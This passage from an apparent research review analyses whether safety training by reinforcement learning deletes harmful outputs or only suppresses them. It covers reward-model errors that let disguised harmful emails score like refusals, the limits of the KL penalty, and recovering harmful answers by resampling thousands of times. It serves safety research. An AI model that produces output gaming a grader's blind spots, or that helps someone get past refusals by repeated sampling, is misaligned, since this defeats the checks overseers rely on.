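So far the reward has been correct for every response. Suppose instead that one harmful email in a thousand is disguised well enough for the reward model to score it as highly as a refusal. These disguised emails start with a total probability of 0.0006. Because they get the same reward as refusals, their ratio to refusals stays the same, and their probability rises to about 0.0015 as the other harmful emails vanish. Lowering β does not reduce this probability. At β = 0.05, the probability of a correctly graded harmful email has fallen to 3 in a billion, but someone who asks about 460 times still has an even chance of getting a disguised one.

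If the reward model scores the disguised emails higher than refusals, their probability relative to refusals grows exponentially with the difference in score. A difference of just 0.1 at β = 0.05 raises their probability to about 1.1%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that the reward lost by training on an imperfect reward model grows exponentially with the size of the model's error and with 1/β. A weak penalty (small β) therefore amplifies harmful outputs that the reward model scores too highly, even as it removes those the model scores correctly.

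*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) considers a more extreme case, in which a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, so huge errors are rare but not negligibly rare. It proves that a model can then earn unlimited reward while its divergence from the base model shrinks towards zero, with no guarantee that its answers are good. A reward limited to 0 and 1 cannot have errors that large, but it can still score the disguised email wrongly.

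This changes the prediction we should draw from premise 3. The harmful answers most likely to remain after training are those the grader failed to recognise, which are not necessarily those the reference model gave most often.

### Training stops before the optimum

The formula describes the policy that maximises the objective, but Fan cautions that practical algorithms optimise approximations to the objective and may not reach that policy. One obstacle is that the training signal becomes small when a model's rewards hardly vary, as shown by earlier work cited in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026). This happens as safety training succeeds, because a model that almost always refuses almost always gets the same reward.

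Suppose a model has one adjustable number, the log-odds ℓ of giving the harmful answer, and p is the corresponding probability. If refusals earn a reward of 1 and harmful answers earn 0, gradient ascent on the average reward changes ℓ at a rate of −p(1 − p). Once p is small, halving it takes about 1/p units of training time, so going from 1% to 0.5% takes about 100 units, the next halving takes 200, and the one after that takes 400.

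GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which softens this slowdown, but a group that contains only refusals still gives no reward signal. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) calls this failure gradient starvation. With groups of eight, a harmful answer appears in about one group in 13 if its probability is 1%, one in 125 if it is 0.1%, one in about 1,800 if it is 7 in 100,000, and one in 40 million if it is 3 in a billion. No training run could reduce the probability to 3 in a billion by sampling harmful answers to this request and penalising them. Any KL term in the loss still acts in the groups that contain only refusals, pulling the model back towards the reference.

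The same paper describes a simple remedy: give every success an advantage of +1 and every failure −1, whatever else is in the group. A developer could therefore keep reinforcing refusals after harmful answers have stopped appearing. The probability that training leaves on harmful answers depends on details like this one, which the formula omits.

Published results also show a much smaller effect than the formula predicts. *Safety Instincts* (2025) rewarded models for confident answers, because unsafe answers tend to be less certain, and varied β. The trained model withstood 93.6% of attacks at β = 0.01, 98.3% at 0.005 and 99.7% at 0.0001. Attacks succeeded less often as β fell, as expected. But if a single reward gap accounted for the first two figures, the odds rule would predict a success rate near 10⁻⁶⁰ at β = 0.0001, whereas the measured rate was 0.3%.

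The figures average over many attacks, so they do not test this cleanly. A handful of prompts on which the reward never favoured refusal would be enough to keep the average up. But whether harmful answers remain because training was unfinished or because it covered prompts unevenly, β alone is a poor predictor of how many remain. The weakest penalty also lowered scores by 5.6 points on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, and by 3.7 on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, so developers cannot simply keep lowering β until the harmful answers are gone.

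### Weak penalties, and none

Developers set β in very different ways. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, an early codebase adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near a target, while the current version of open-instruct, an open-source training codebase, fixes it at 0.05. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write code for graphics processors, tried 0.001 but dropped the penalty after the reward stopped improving. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) reports training a science and mathematics model without the penalty because the reference model did not fit in memory alongside the model being trained.

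These examples come from reasoning and programming, and safety training may use stronger penalties. But if the formula applied at β = 0.001 with a reward gap of 1, the harmful answer in the table would have a probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁴. That is comparable to the chance of producing one particular short email by picking tokens at random. So the same formula used to argue that harmful answers survive also implies that, at settings some developers use, they would practically never appear.

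The starting model still influences the result when the penalty is removed. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, with a yes-or-no reward and under certain simplifying conditions, on-policy training without a penalty converges to the fully rewarded distribution closest to the starting one. This is the starting model with its bad answers deleted and its good ones in their original proportions. Dymetman finds that, as β shrinks to zero, the formula approaches the same distribution. Training without a penalty and shrinking β therefore both approach complete deletion of the bad answers, but neither reaches it in a finite time.

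*Rate or Fate?* (2026) follows the total probability of bad answers during training. It finds that without a penalty, this total approaches 0 if the noisy reward favours good answers on balance, and 1 if it favours bad ones. With any penalty, the total settles somewhere in between. The penalty therefore guarantees that some probability of bad answers remains, but it also stops a bad reward from driving that probability to 1.

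It is unclear whether dropping the penalty matters in practice. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and reported average accuracy of 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without it. *APO* (2025) found that a model that handles images and text improved faster at first without the penalty, then declined as it drifted from its reference model and lost earlier knowledge. Training length may explain part of the difference between these results.

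Even a penalty that appears in the code may not do what the formula assumes. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines four common ways of implementing it, only one of which gives the right training signal on average. GRPO uses one of the other three, so it does not optimise the objective from which the formula comes. Another version has no effect on average, so a developer who used it would be training without a penalty, perhaps without knowing it. In the paper's tests on mathematics, two of the three faulty versions made training unstable or caused it to collapse.

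The proportions that the formula keeps constant may also change in practice. A real network may be unable to represent the distribution that the formula describes, and Dymetman argues that a small β then drives the network towards a few acceptable outputs that it can represent easily. In his smallest example, a toy model writes sequences of three tokens, and nine sequences count as correct. At β = 0.2 the trained model put 97% of its probability on three of them, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on one. In safety training, this might produce one stock refusal in place of many different ones.

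Sampling also changes the relative probabilities of answers. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski et al., 2026) shows that correct answers missing from a sampled group can lose probability even while correct answers as a whole gain it. Chance probably affects harmful answers in a similar way, because training directly penalises only the ones it samples. A rare kind of phishing email may therefore go unpenalised while a common kind is penalised.

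### Shared weights

The formula treats each prompt separately, with its own Z. A language model cannot do this, because it uses the same weights for every prompt. Training it to refuse one phishing request changes its answers to other phishing requests, to malware requests and to harmless questions about email. The refusal might extend to prompts that training never included, or it might fail on a jailbreak that is unlike any training prompt. On a prompt that training did not affect, the harmful answer keeps its original probability of 0.6, whatever the value of β.

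Latif and colleagues calculate that if the average KL divergence on a set of prompts is κ, the rate of unsafe answers to those prompts cannot have changed by more than √(κ/2). A divergence of 0.02, for example, limits the change to 10 percentage points. But this limit applies only to the prompts on which κ was measured. Latif and colleagues trained with a safety instruction and then removed it, so the small divergences in their training logs placed no limit on the change in ordinary chat. They also point out that some changes to the weights barely affect the model's answers to the training prompts. These changes barely raise the measured KL divergence, however much they alter the model's answers to other prompts.

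Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using GRPO with no KL penalty. Its scores on unrelated benchmarks barely moved, while SFT reached similar performance on the new tasks but lost old abilities. The model's divergence from the original on the new task predicted much of the forgetting. This suggests that reinforcement learning preserves skills outside the training task, but it does not show that a penalised skill is preserved, because the benchmarks tested useful abilities that nobody was trying to suppress.

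In a smaller experiment with handwritten digits, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the distribution closest to the original model's that still got every answer right, then trained the model on that distribution with SFT. The resulting model forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. What a model keeps therefore seems to depend more on the target distribution than on the algorithm, and SFT aimed at a nearby distribution could count as reweighting too.

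### What is left of premise 3

Premise 3, taken literally, was never in doubt. The formula also implies that if all harmful answers earn the same reward, those that remain after training are as varied and competent as before.

The rest of the argument also requires harmful answers to remain common enough to find on some prompts, which the formula cannot establish. Mistaken rewards, fading training signals and prompts outside the training set are reasons to expect more harmful answers than it predicts, while repeated rounds of training and refusals that generalise across prompts are reasons to expect fewer. Only measuring the probability of harmful answers after training can show which effects are larger.

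A harmful output with a tiny remaining probability has not been removed either, because the reweighting can be reversed. Multiplying the trained model's probabilities by exp(−r/β) and rescaling restores the reference model exactly, however small the probabilities have become. On-policy training could not restore the output from a probability of 3 in a billion, but SFT on harmful examples could. The amount of retraining needed depends on the weights and cannot be calculated from the formula. Stronger suppression may make the behaviour harder to restore. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that, within the range it tested, models given safety training with a smaller β scored higher on safety after later fine-tuning.

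## What experiments with verifiable rewards show about behaviours kept and lost

Premise 1 is that reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model gives answers it could already give. Mathematics and programming are good places to test this because an automatic check can grade thousands of answers to the same problem. Researchers can then see whether the trained model solves any problems that the original could not.

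The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one try from 1% to 50%. With 256 tries, the original model has a 92% chance of solving it at least once and the trained model is practically certain to, so most of the difference disappears. If the original model had no real chance of solving the problem, the gap would remain however many tries both models got.

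### Base models catch up

Yue and colleagues ran this comparison on Llama-3.1-8B and on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The trained versions came directly from the base models, using GRPO with a reward only for correct answers. On six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of samples and then overtook them. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. On AIME 2024, a hard competition for school students, the base model also solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. In a separate training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

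Given enough attempts, a model can reach a right answer by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models still solved. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Programming problems showed the same pattern, and a lucky guess is less likely there because a program must pass every test.

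The trained models were also more repetitive, which could have made them miss some solutions. Yue and colleagues made the trained models' sampling more random until the answers varied as much as the base model's, but the trained models still fell behind. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 also didn't help. It left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, which is surprising because the penalty is meant to keep a model close to its starting point.

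### More problems lost than gained

Pass@k is an average, so it could stay the same even if a model gained the ability to solve ten problems and lost the ability to solve ten others. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore tracked each problem separately. They gave the starting model and the trained model the same number of tries, between 1,024 and 8,192 in most comparisons, and recorded which of them solved the problem at least once. Most of the starting models had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, so they were not base models in the strict sense.

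| Trained model | Both solved | Gained (only the trained model solved) | Lost (only the starting model solved) | Neither solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B (mathematics only, 256 tries) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

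Every model lost more problems than it gained. Some of these changes are luck, because a model that solves a problem once in several thousand tries may solve it in one batch of samples and not in the next. But luck should produce about as many gains as losses, so it could explain 23 losses against 16 gains, but not 175 against 48.

The ProRL result matters most because Nvidia researchers designed ProRL to make a model learn something new. They trained the model for much longer than usual, on puzzles as well as mathematics, and periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty so that the trained model could keep changing. They reported many tasks on which the starting model always failed, however often they sampled it, but the trained model succeeded every time.

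In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues, four of whom had helped develop ProRL, retested the model on tasks that ProRL's developers had singled out as hard for the starting model. The starting model often wrote its answers in a form that the automatic check rejected, whereas ProRL had been trained on the same family of tasks, so they clarified the instructions and made the check more lenient. On a task about dice, the starting model then solved none of the problems with four tries at each, 54% with 2,048 tries and all of them with 8,192. ProRL solved them all with only 32 tries at each. ProRL was much more reliable on this task, but it solved no problems that the starting model couldn't.

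Some of ProRL's gains held up. On boxnet, a planning task, it solved 49% of problems after 16,384 tries, compared with 35% for the starting model. Of the 48 problems in the table that ProRL solved and the starting model did not, 39 were outside mathematics.

The losses are harder to explain, because ideal reweighting cannot cause them. Wu, Xuan and colleagues prove that no correct answer becomes less probable in the closed-form optimum, so pass@k could not fall for any k. The losses could come from shared weights or chance in sampling, both of which the formula leaves out.

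Wu, Xuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset with both supervised fine-tuning (SFT, or training by imitation) and reinforcement learning. Given 256 tries per problem, the SFT model solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six benchmarks. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved fewer than the base model on four of the six.

### Evidence that training adds something

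Wen and colleagues argue that base models catch up partly by luck. Their measure, CoT-pass@k, counts an answer only if the chain of thought (the reasoning written out before the answer) is also correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and had an 8-billion-parameter model check each chain of thought several times. The base model caught up as usual on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed well ahead on CoT-pass@k for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 problems appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised them. The trained model's lead was smaller on two easier benchmarks, and it showed no improvement on Minerva.

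Their proof explains how a reward for final answers could improve reasoning that nobody grades. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, faulty reasoning does so 30% of the time, and 20% of the model's attempts use sound reasoning. The average reward is then 0.42 and the standard deviation about 0.49. A sound attempt gets an advantage of about +0.97 on average and a faulty one about −0.24, so GRPO makes sound reasoning more common.

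This is a good reason to distrust pass@k on problems with short numerical answers. It is weaker evidence that training teaches new kinds of reasoning, because the proof describes a kind of reweighting. The gap in CoT-pass@k may also partly reflect how much working the models show. Wen and colleagues count incomplete reasoning as incorrect, and Wu, Xuan and colleagues found that the same base model's answers averaged 1,426 tokens, compared with 4,989 for the DAPO version.

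Under ordinary GRPO, a model learns nothing from problems it never solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, worked around this with three rounds of training. In each round, they used 256 samples per problem to find the limit of what the model could solve, trained it to imitate a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems near that limit, and then ran GRPO. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the original models had failed, but failed 38 that the original models had solved.

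The new solutions may come more from the teacher than from reinforcement learning, and the main comparison does not include a model that received only the teacher's examples. Some of the starting scores also look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues used to check competition mathematics, solved only 15.2% of MATH500 in one try. A smaller DeepSeek model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 85% on the same benchmark in Wu, Xuan and colleagues' tests. If a length limit or a strict answer format lowered the starting scores, some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish answers and format them correctly.

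The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on how well the model already fits the task. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025, published at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with correct, random and deliberately wrong rewards.

| Reward | MATH500 (mathematics) | SynLogic (logic puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8% | 1.5% |
| Correct answers | 71.0% | 42.6% |
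| Random | 57.5% | 10.2% |
| Wrong answers | 57.0% | 0.0% |

Rewarding wrong answers can hardly teach a model mathematics, so the improvement from 40.8% to 57.0% presumably came from ability the model already had. The model could complete some MATH500 questions from their opening words, so memorised test problems might explain the improvement. But rewarding wrong answers also raised the score from 27.2% to 60.8% on invented arithmetic operations, where the model showed no sign of memorisation.

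The SynLogic result looks much more like learning, because only correct rewards helped a lot. But the scores are averages over eight tries, so we can't tell from them whether the original model would have solved the same puzzles in several thousand tries.

Reweighting can also produce something new by changing many small choices at once. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared the probabilities that base and trained models gave to each next token. The probabilities barely differed at more than 83% of positions for one trained model and more than 98% for another. Where they did differ, training had mostly moved probability between tokens that were already likely under the base model. Inserting a small share of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers recovered the gain in accuracy.

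Suppose a solution depends on 20 such choices and the base model gets each right one time in ten. It would produce the whole solution about once in 10²⁰ tries. A model that gets each choice right nine times in ten would succeed 12% of the time. Premise 1 could therefore be false of whole answers even if it is true of every token.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and find solutions with structures absent from training. They seemed to reuse smaller steps they had already mastered. A safety-trained model might likewise retain all the parts of a harmful plan but be unlikely to put them together.

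### Where the dispute stood in late 2026

By the second half of 2026, some researchers had concluded that both sides were partly right, because the same training run can add some solutions and lose others. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that if one of eight sampled answers is correct, the model's chance of solving the problem in a single attempt is probably around 1/8. At that rate, pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct, is already almost 1. Most updates therefore go to problems where pass@256 cannot noticeably improve, while the training keeps narrowing the range of answers.

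In their experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, continuing training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data barely raised pass@1 on two hard benchmarks, from 37.3% to 37.7%, and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems with no correct answer among the eight samples, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Training on such problems can only make the sampled wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for answers that the model has not tried.

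*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) still describes the question as under debate, and offers an explanation for the conflicting results. In a small experiment, the researchers pretrained a network on images of handwritten digits, some common and others rare, then used GRPO to train it mainly on the rare ones. Pass@k rose at first, then fell as the network forgot the common digits. They argue that language models behave similarly. In a field the model knows well, such as mathematics, forgetting cancels out the gains from hard problems. In an unfamiliar field there is less to forget, so the gains show, as they did in ProRL's results on puzzles.

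Nguyen and colleagues also found that RLVR usually leaves a language model's internal representations close to those of the starting model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly reports that, in arithmetic, training changed the model's output probabilities but not its internal representations of reasoning errors.

The order of training matters too. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning after SFT on the same questions mainly made existing solutions more reliable. When reinforcement learning started directly from a pretraining checkpoint, it raised both pass@1 and pass@32. But 32 tries are too few to show that the solutions were new, since Yue and colleagues' base models often needed more than that to catch up with the models trained by reinforcement learning. Safety training usually resembles the first case, because SFT on refusals comes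 before any reinforcement learning.

Premise 1 therefore fairly describes ordinary RLVR on tasks that a model already handles well, but it does not always hold. Longer training, harder problems and unfamiliar tasks can all bring within practical reach answers that were previously beyond it. Wen and colleagues note that most studies use models with at most 32 billion parameters because of the cost, so the evidence is weaker for the largest models.

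### From correct answers to refusals

In work on reasoning, researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can raise the probability of answers a model almost never gave before. Even a method that teaches a model nothing new might work very well for safety training, which has to make answers the model already gives less likely.

The lost problems suggest that training can make some outputs unreachable by repeated sampling. ProRL's starting model solved 2,563 problems, and the trained model failed 175 of them, about 7%, even with a thousand or more tries at each. This happened even though training rewards correct answers. Training penalises harmful answers whenever it samples them, so they should be easier to lose. Anyone who relies on Yue and colleagues for premise 1 will therefore have trouble defending premise 4, because the same experiments show outputs that repeated sampling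 no longer finds.

The comparison with safety training is limited because many of the lost answers were probably rare to begin with. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes losses among borderline problems, which the base model solves only some of the time. A base model that writes a phishing email in 60% of its answers would have to change much more to lose that behaviour.

A model may still be able to produce an output that no longer appears in its samples. Wu, Xuan and colleagues calculate that if a model fails all 8,192 tries at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.037%, at 95% confidence. A chatbot that gave harmful answers at that rate would give about 370 of them in a million requests.

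There is also some evidence that the lost solutions leave traces. Wu, Xuan and colleagues measured the models' perplexity on correct solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. On AIME 2024 problems that ProRL had lost, it rose from 1.70 in the starting model to 2.12 in the trained one, which makes a given 100-token solution nearly 4 billion times less likely. But the lost solutions were still far more predictable to the trained model than solutions to problems neither model could solve, where perplexity was 8.76 in the starting model and 14.91 in ProRL. This comparison involves only a few problems, and the lost ones may simply be easier. Retraining both ProRL and a comparison model would be a better test.

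Reinforcement learning can bring the rate of harmful answers much closer to zero than the rate of wrong answers to hard mathematics problems. A model that cannot solve a problem keeps giving wrong answers however heavily training penalises them, but almost any model can refuse, and nearly the same refusal works for every harmful request.

Safety training has to teach a model which requests to refuse, because a model that refuses everything is useless. A habit of refusing harmful requests can spread to harmless ones, whereas a correct answer to one mathematics problem does not make another answer wrong. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning for the language model Beam used both kinds of request and a judge that took the context into account. During this stage, the model became better at refusing harmful requests and worse at helping with harmless ones,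 and a later stage of training reversed both changes. If a jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless, the harmful answer may be the most likely response to that prompt, even if it never appears in thousands of samples for the plain request.

Good reasoning is also less closely tied to good answers in safety than in mathematics. Wen and colleagues' proof assumes that sound reasoning leads to rewarded answers more often than faulty reasoning does. But a model can think through a harmful plan and then refuse. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes training that rewards a model for exploring harmful reasoning when that is useful and for ending with a safe answer. The resulting model refused fewer harmless requests without becoming less safe. Rewarding safe final answers therefore doesn't necessarily make harmful reasoning rarer.

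Finally, mathematics benchmarks measure average performance, but safety also depends on the worst case. If a safety-trained model no longer gave harmful answers to 93% of requests, an attacker could still use the other 7%.

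## Recovering harmful outputs by asking again

Someone who asks for a phishing email and gets a refusal can send the same request again. The second reply may differ from the first, and the ten-thousandth may be the email. This is the first of the three routes in premise 4. If a model gives a harmful answer to a request with probability p, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k tries follows the same formula as pass@k:

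1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| p | 100 tries | 10,000 tries | 1 million tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

If each try has probability p of producing a harmful output, the chance of getting at least one in k tries is roughly k times p while k is far below 1/p. The chance reaches about 63% when k equals 1/p and is close to 100% when k equals 5/p. Whether asking again works therefore depends on p and on how many times someone is willing to try.

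The formula applies to one request at a time, and using an average p for many requests can be badly misleading. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 2% of the time for half of all requests and almost never for the other half. The average is 1%, so the formula predicts that 100 tries will produce at least one harmful answer for 63% of requests, and 10,000 tries will do so for nearly all of them. The true figures are 43% and 50%.

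In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) allow for these differences by assuming that p varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have not succeeded after N tries then shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where α is small if many requests have a p close to zero. If α is 0.4, for example, 40% of the requests that have failed so far will still have failed after ten times as many tries. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the share that would succeed within 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The error was 12.04 points for a simpler method that used each request's observed success rate as its p, and so assumed that any request with no success in 100 tries would never succeed.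 Their tests used jailbreaks, so their success rates do not apply to plain requests.

### Ten thousand answers to every request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test with plain requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT collection, unaltered, to five open models with safety training. One request asks how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. Each model answered each request once greedily, choosing the most probable token at every step, and then 10,000 times by random sampling. A small language model trained as the StrongREJECT grader scored every answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

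| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in both how the model chose its answers and how many it gave, but the number of samples clearly matters. On a subset of 100 requests, taking 100 random samples per request produced at least one harmful answer for 11% of requests with Llama-3.1-8B, 17% with Qwen2.5-7B and 5% with Phi-4. Llama-3.1-8B therefore looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at 100 samples, but the order reversed after about 1,000. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports a similar problem with a small Gemma model, whose estimated failure rate started near zero and settled only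 after a moderate number of repeats.

For Llama-3.1-8B, these results support premise 4. Someone with a downloaded copy can get harmful answers to most of the requests it refuses by generating 10,000 answers to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the same test found no harmful answers to 82% of the requests. The true rates for those requests could still be as high as 0.03%, so this doesn't prove that training removed the behaviour, but it does show that training can suppress it enough that 10,000 attempts fail to produce it.

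Lack of ability probably does not explain the spread, because the smallest of the five models, Llama-3.2-1B, gave harmful answers to the most requests. Differences in safety training are a more natural explanation, but the models also differ in size, pretraining data and much else. Angell and colleagues did not test the base models or the intermediate training stages, so their results do not show how far safety training lowered each probability. Olmo's low figure is not good evidence about reinforcement learning either, since SFT accounts for most of the fall in that model family's unsafe answers.

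### Probabilities too small to count

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability. Counting harmful answers in a sample is a poor way to estimate that probability when they are rare. If the probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, 500 samples have only about a 5% chance of including one.

Angell and colleagues get around this with importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They draw answers from a less safe copy of the model, which gives harmful answers much more often, and then correct for the difference. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to request x, q(y | x) the probability that the copy gives it, and h(y) a label that is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The probability they want is the sum of p(y | x) h(y) over all answers.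 Multiplying and dividing by q leaves it unchanged:

Σ p(y | x) h(y) = Σ q(y | x) · [ p(y | x) / q(y | x) ] · h(y)

The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from the copy, with each harmful answer weighted by the ratio p/q. With k such answers, the estimate is:

(1/k) Σᵢ [ p(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x) ] · h(yᵢ)

Suppose the copy writes a phishing email half the time, and each email is 5,000 times more probable under the copy than under the original. Each email then counts as 1/5,000 and each refusal as zero, so the average is 1 in 10,000. A few hundred samples are enough, because about half of them are phishing emails.

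The estimate is correct on average as long as the copy can produce every harmful answer the original can. But it can be very noisy if the copy writes harmful answers in a style the original would rarely use. Most of the ratios are then tiny, and the result depends on whether the sample includes one of the few large ones. The ideal copy would produce only the original model's harmful answers, in their original proportions. Nobody can sample from that distribution directly, so Angell and colleagues searched a range of candidates for the one closest to it.

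Their estimates from 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting. It also worked for two faults that appear in replies to harmless questions, flattering the user and inventing facts, and helped most where the fault was rarest.

Some estimates are very small. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was 1.4 in 10 million for Llama-3.1-8B and 5 in a trillion for Phi-4. At that last rate, someone would need about 140 billion tries for an even chance of getting a harmful answer, although an ordinary rewording of the question raised the estimate to 0.15%. The comparison with direct counts left out every request for which 10,000 samples had found nothing, so figures far below 1 in 10,000 depend on the mathematics and the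 quality of the copy. Qwen2.5-7B's estimate for the same question was exactly zero, which means only that no sampled answer counted as harmful.

The method also requires the model's weights. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, without using a copy, and repeatedly shift sampling towards partial answers that look more likely to end in the rare event.

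### When the grader is wrong

All these figures depend on a program that decides which answers are harmful, and much of what researchers count as recovered may be useless or harmless text. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much can turn on this. They sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a chat model from 2023, and sampled 100 answers to each at the default settings of Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. With a single answer per request, none of three automatic checks had found a success. With 100 answers, the success rate depended heavily on the check:

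| How they counted a success | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| No phrase from a list of common refusals | 100% |
| A classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| A larger model following StrongREJECT's written criteria | 50% |
| Informal reading by a researcher | about 42% |

Some answers that passed the first check were incoherent text containing words from the request. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found a related weakness in language-model graders. One gave an average harm score of 0.96 out of 1 to replies that introduced a step-by-step guide and then stopped, despite instructions to treat such replies as harmless.

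Taking the best of many samples magnifies these errors. If a grader wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in k tries is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ, the same formula as for real successes but with f in place of p. In an example from Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, a grader that is wrong about 1% of harmless answers, given 50 answers per request, would report success on 39.5% of requests for a model that never did anything harmful. With 10,000 answers per request, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce a reported success rate of 63%, almost exactly what Angell and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-7B.

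As safety training makes harmful answers rarer, a larger share of the answers the grader flags are false positives. When harmful answers are rare and the grader catches all of them, the share of flagged answers that are harmful is roughly p / (p + f), where p is the fraction of answers that are harmful and f is the fraction of harmless answers the grader wrongly flags. If p and f are both 1 in 10,000, half the flagged answers are harmful. If p falls to 1 in a million and f stays the same, only about 1% are.

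A grader that does well on average can be poor at picking the best answer to a single prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a grader on ordinary chat replies. The grader's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but when it picked the best of four replies, it achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have achieved.

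*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested the grader that Angell and colleagues used by having people label 6,642 answers it had flagged as harmful, from four models under several kinds of attack. The labellers rated many of these answers harmless. After an attack that made up to 10,000 attempts per request, one flagged answer was very weak evidence that the model had given a harmful answer. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers before counting a request as broken, whereas Angell and colleagues required only one.

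The human labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model went along with the request, even if the malware it wrote would not have run. The paper also reports that four other graders did little better than chance on these answers. This understates how well they would do on a full set of answers, because one grader had already judged every answer here harmful, rightly or wrongly, which left out the plain refusals that are easy to classify.

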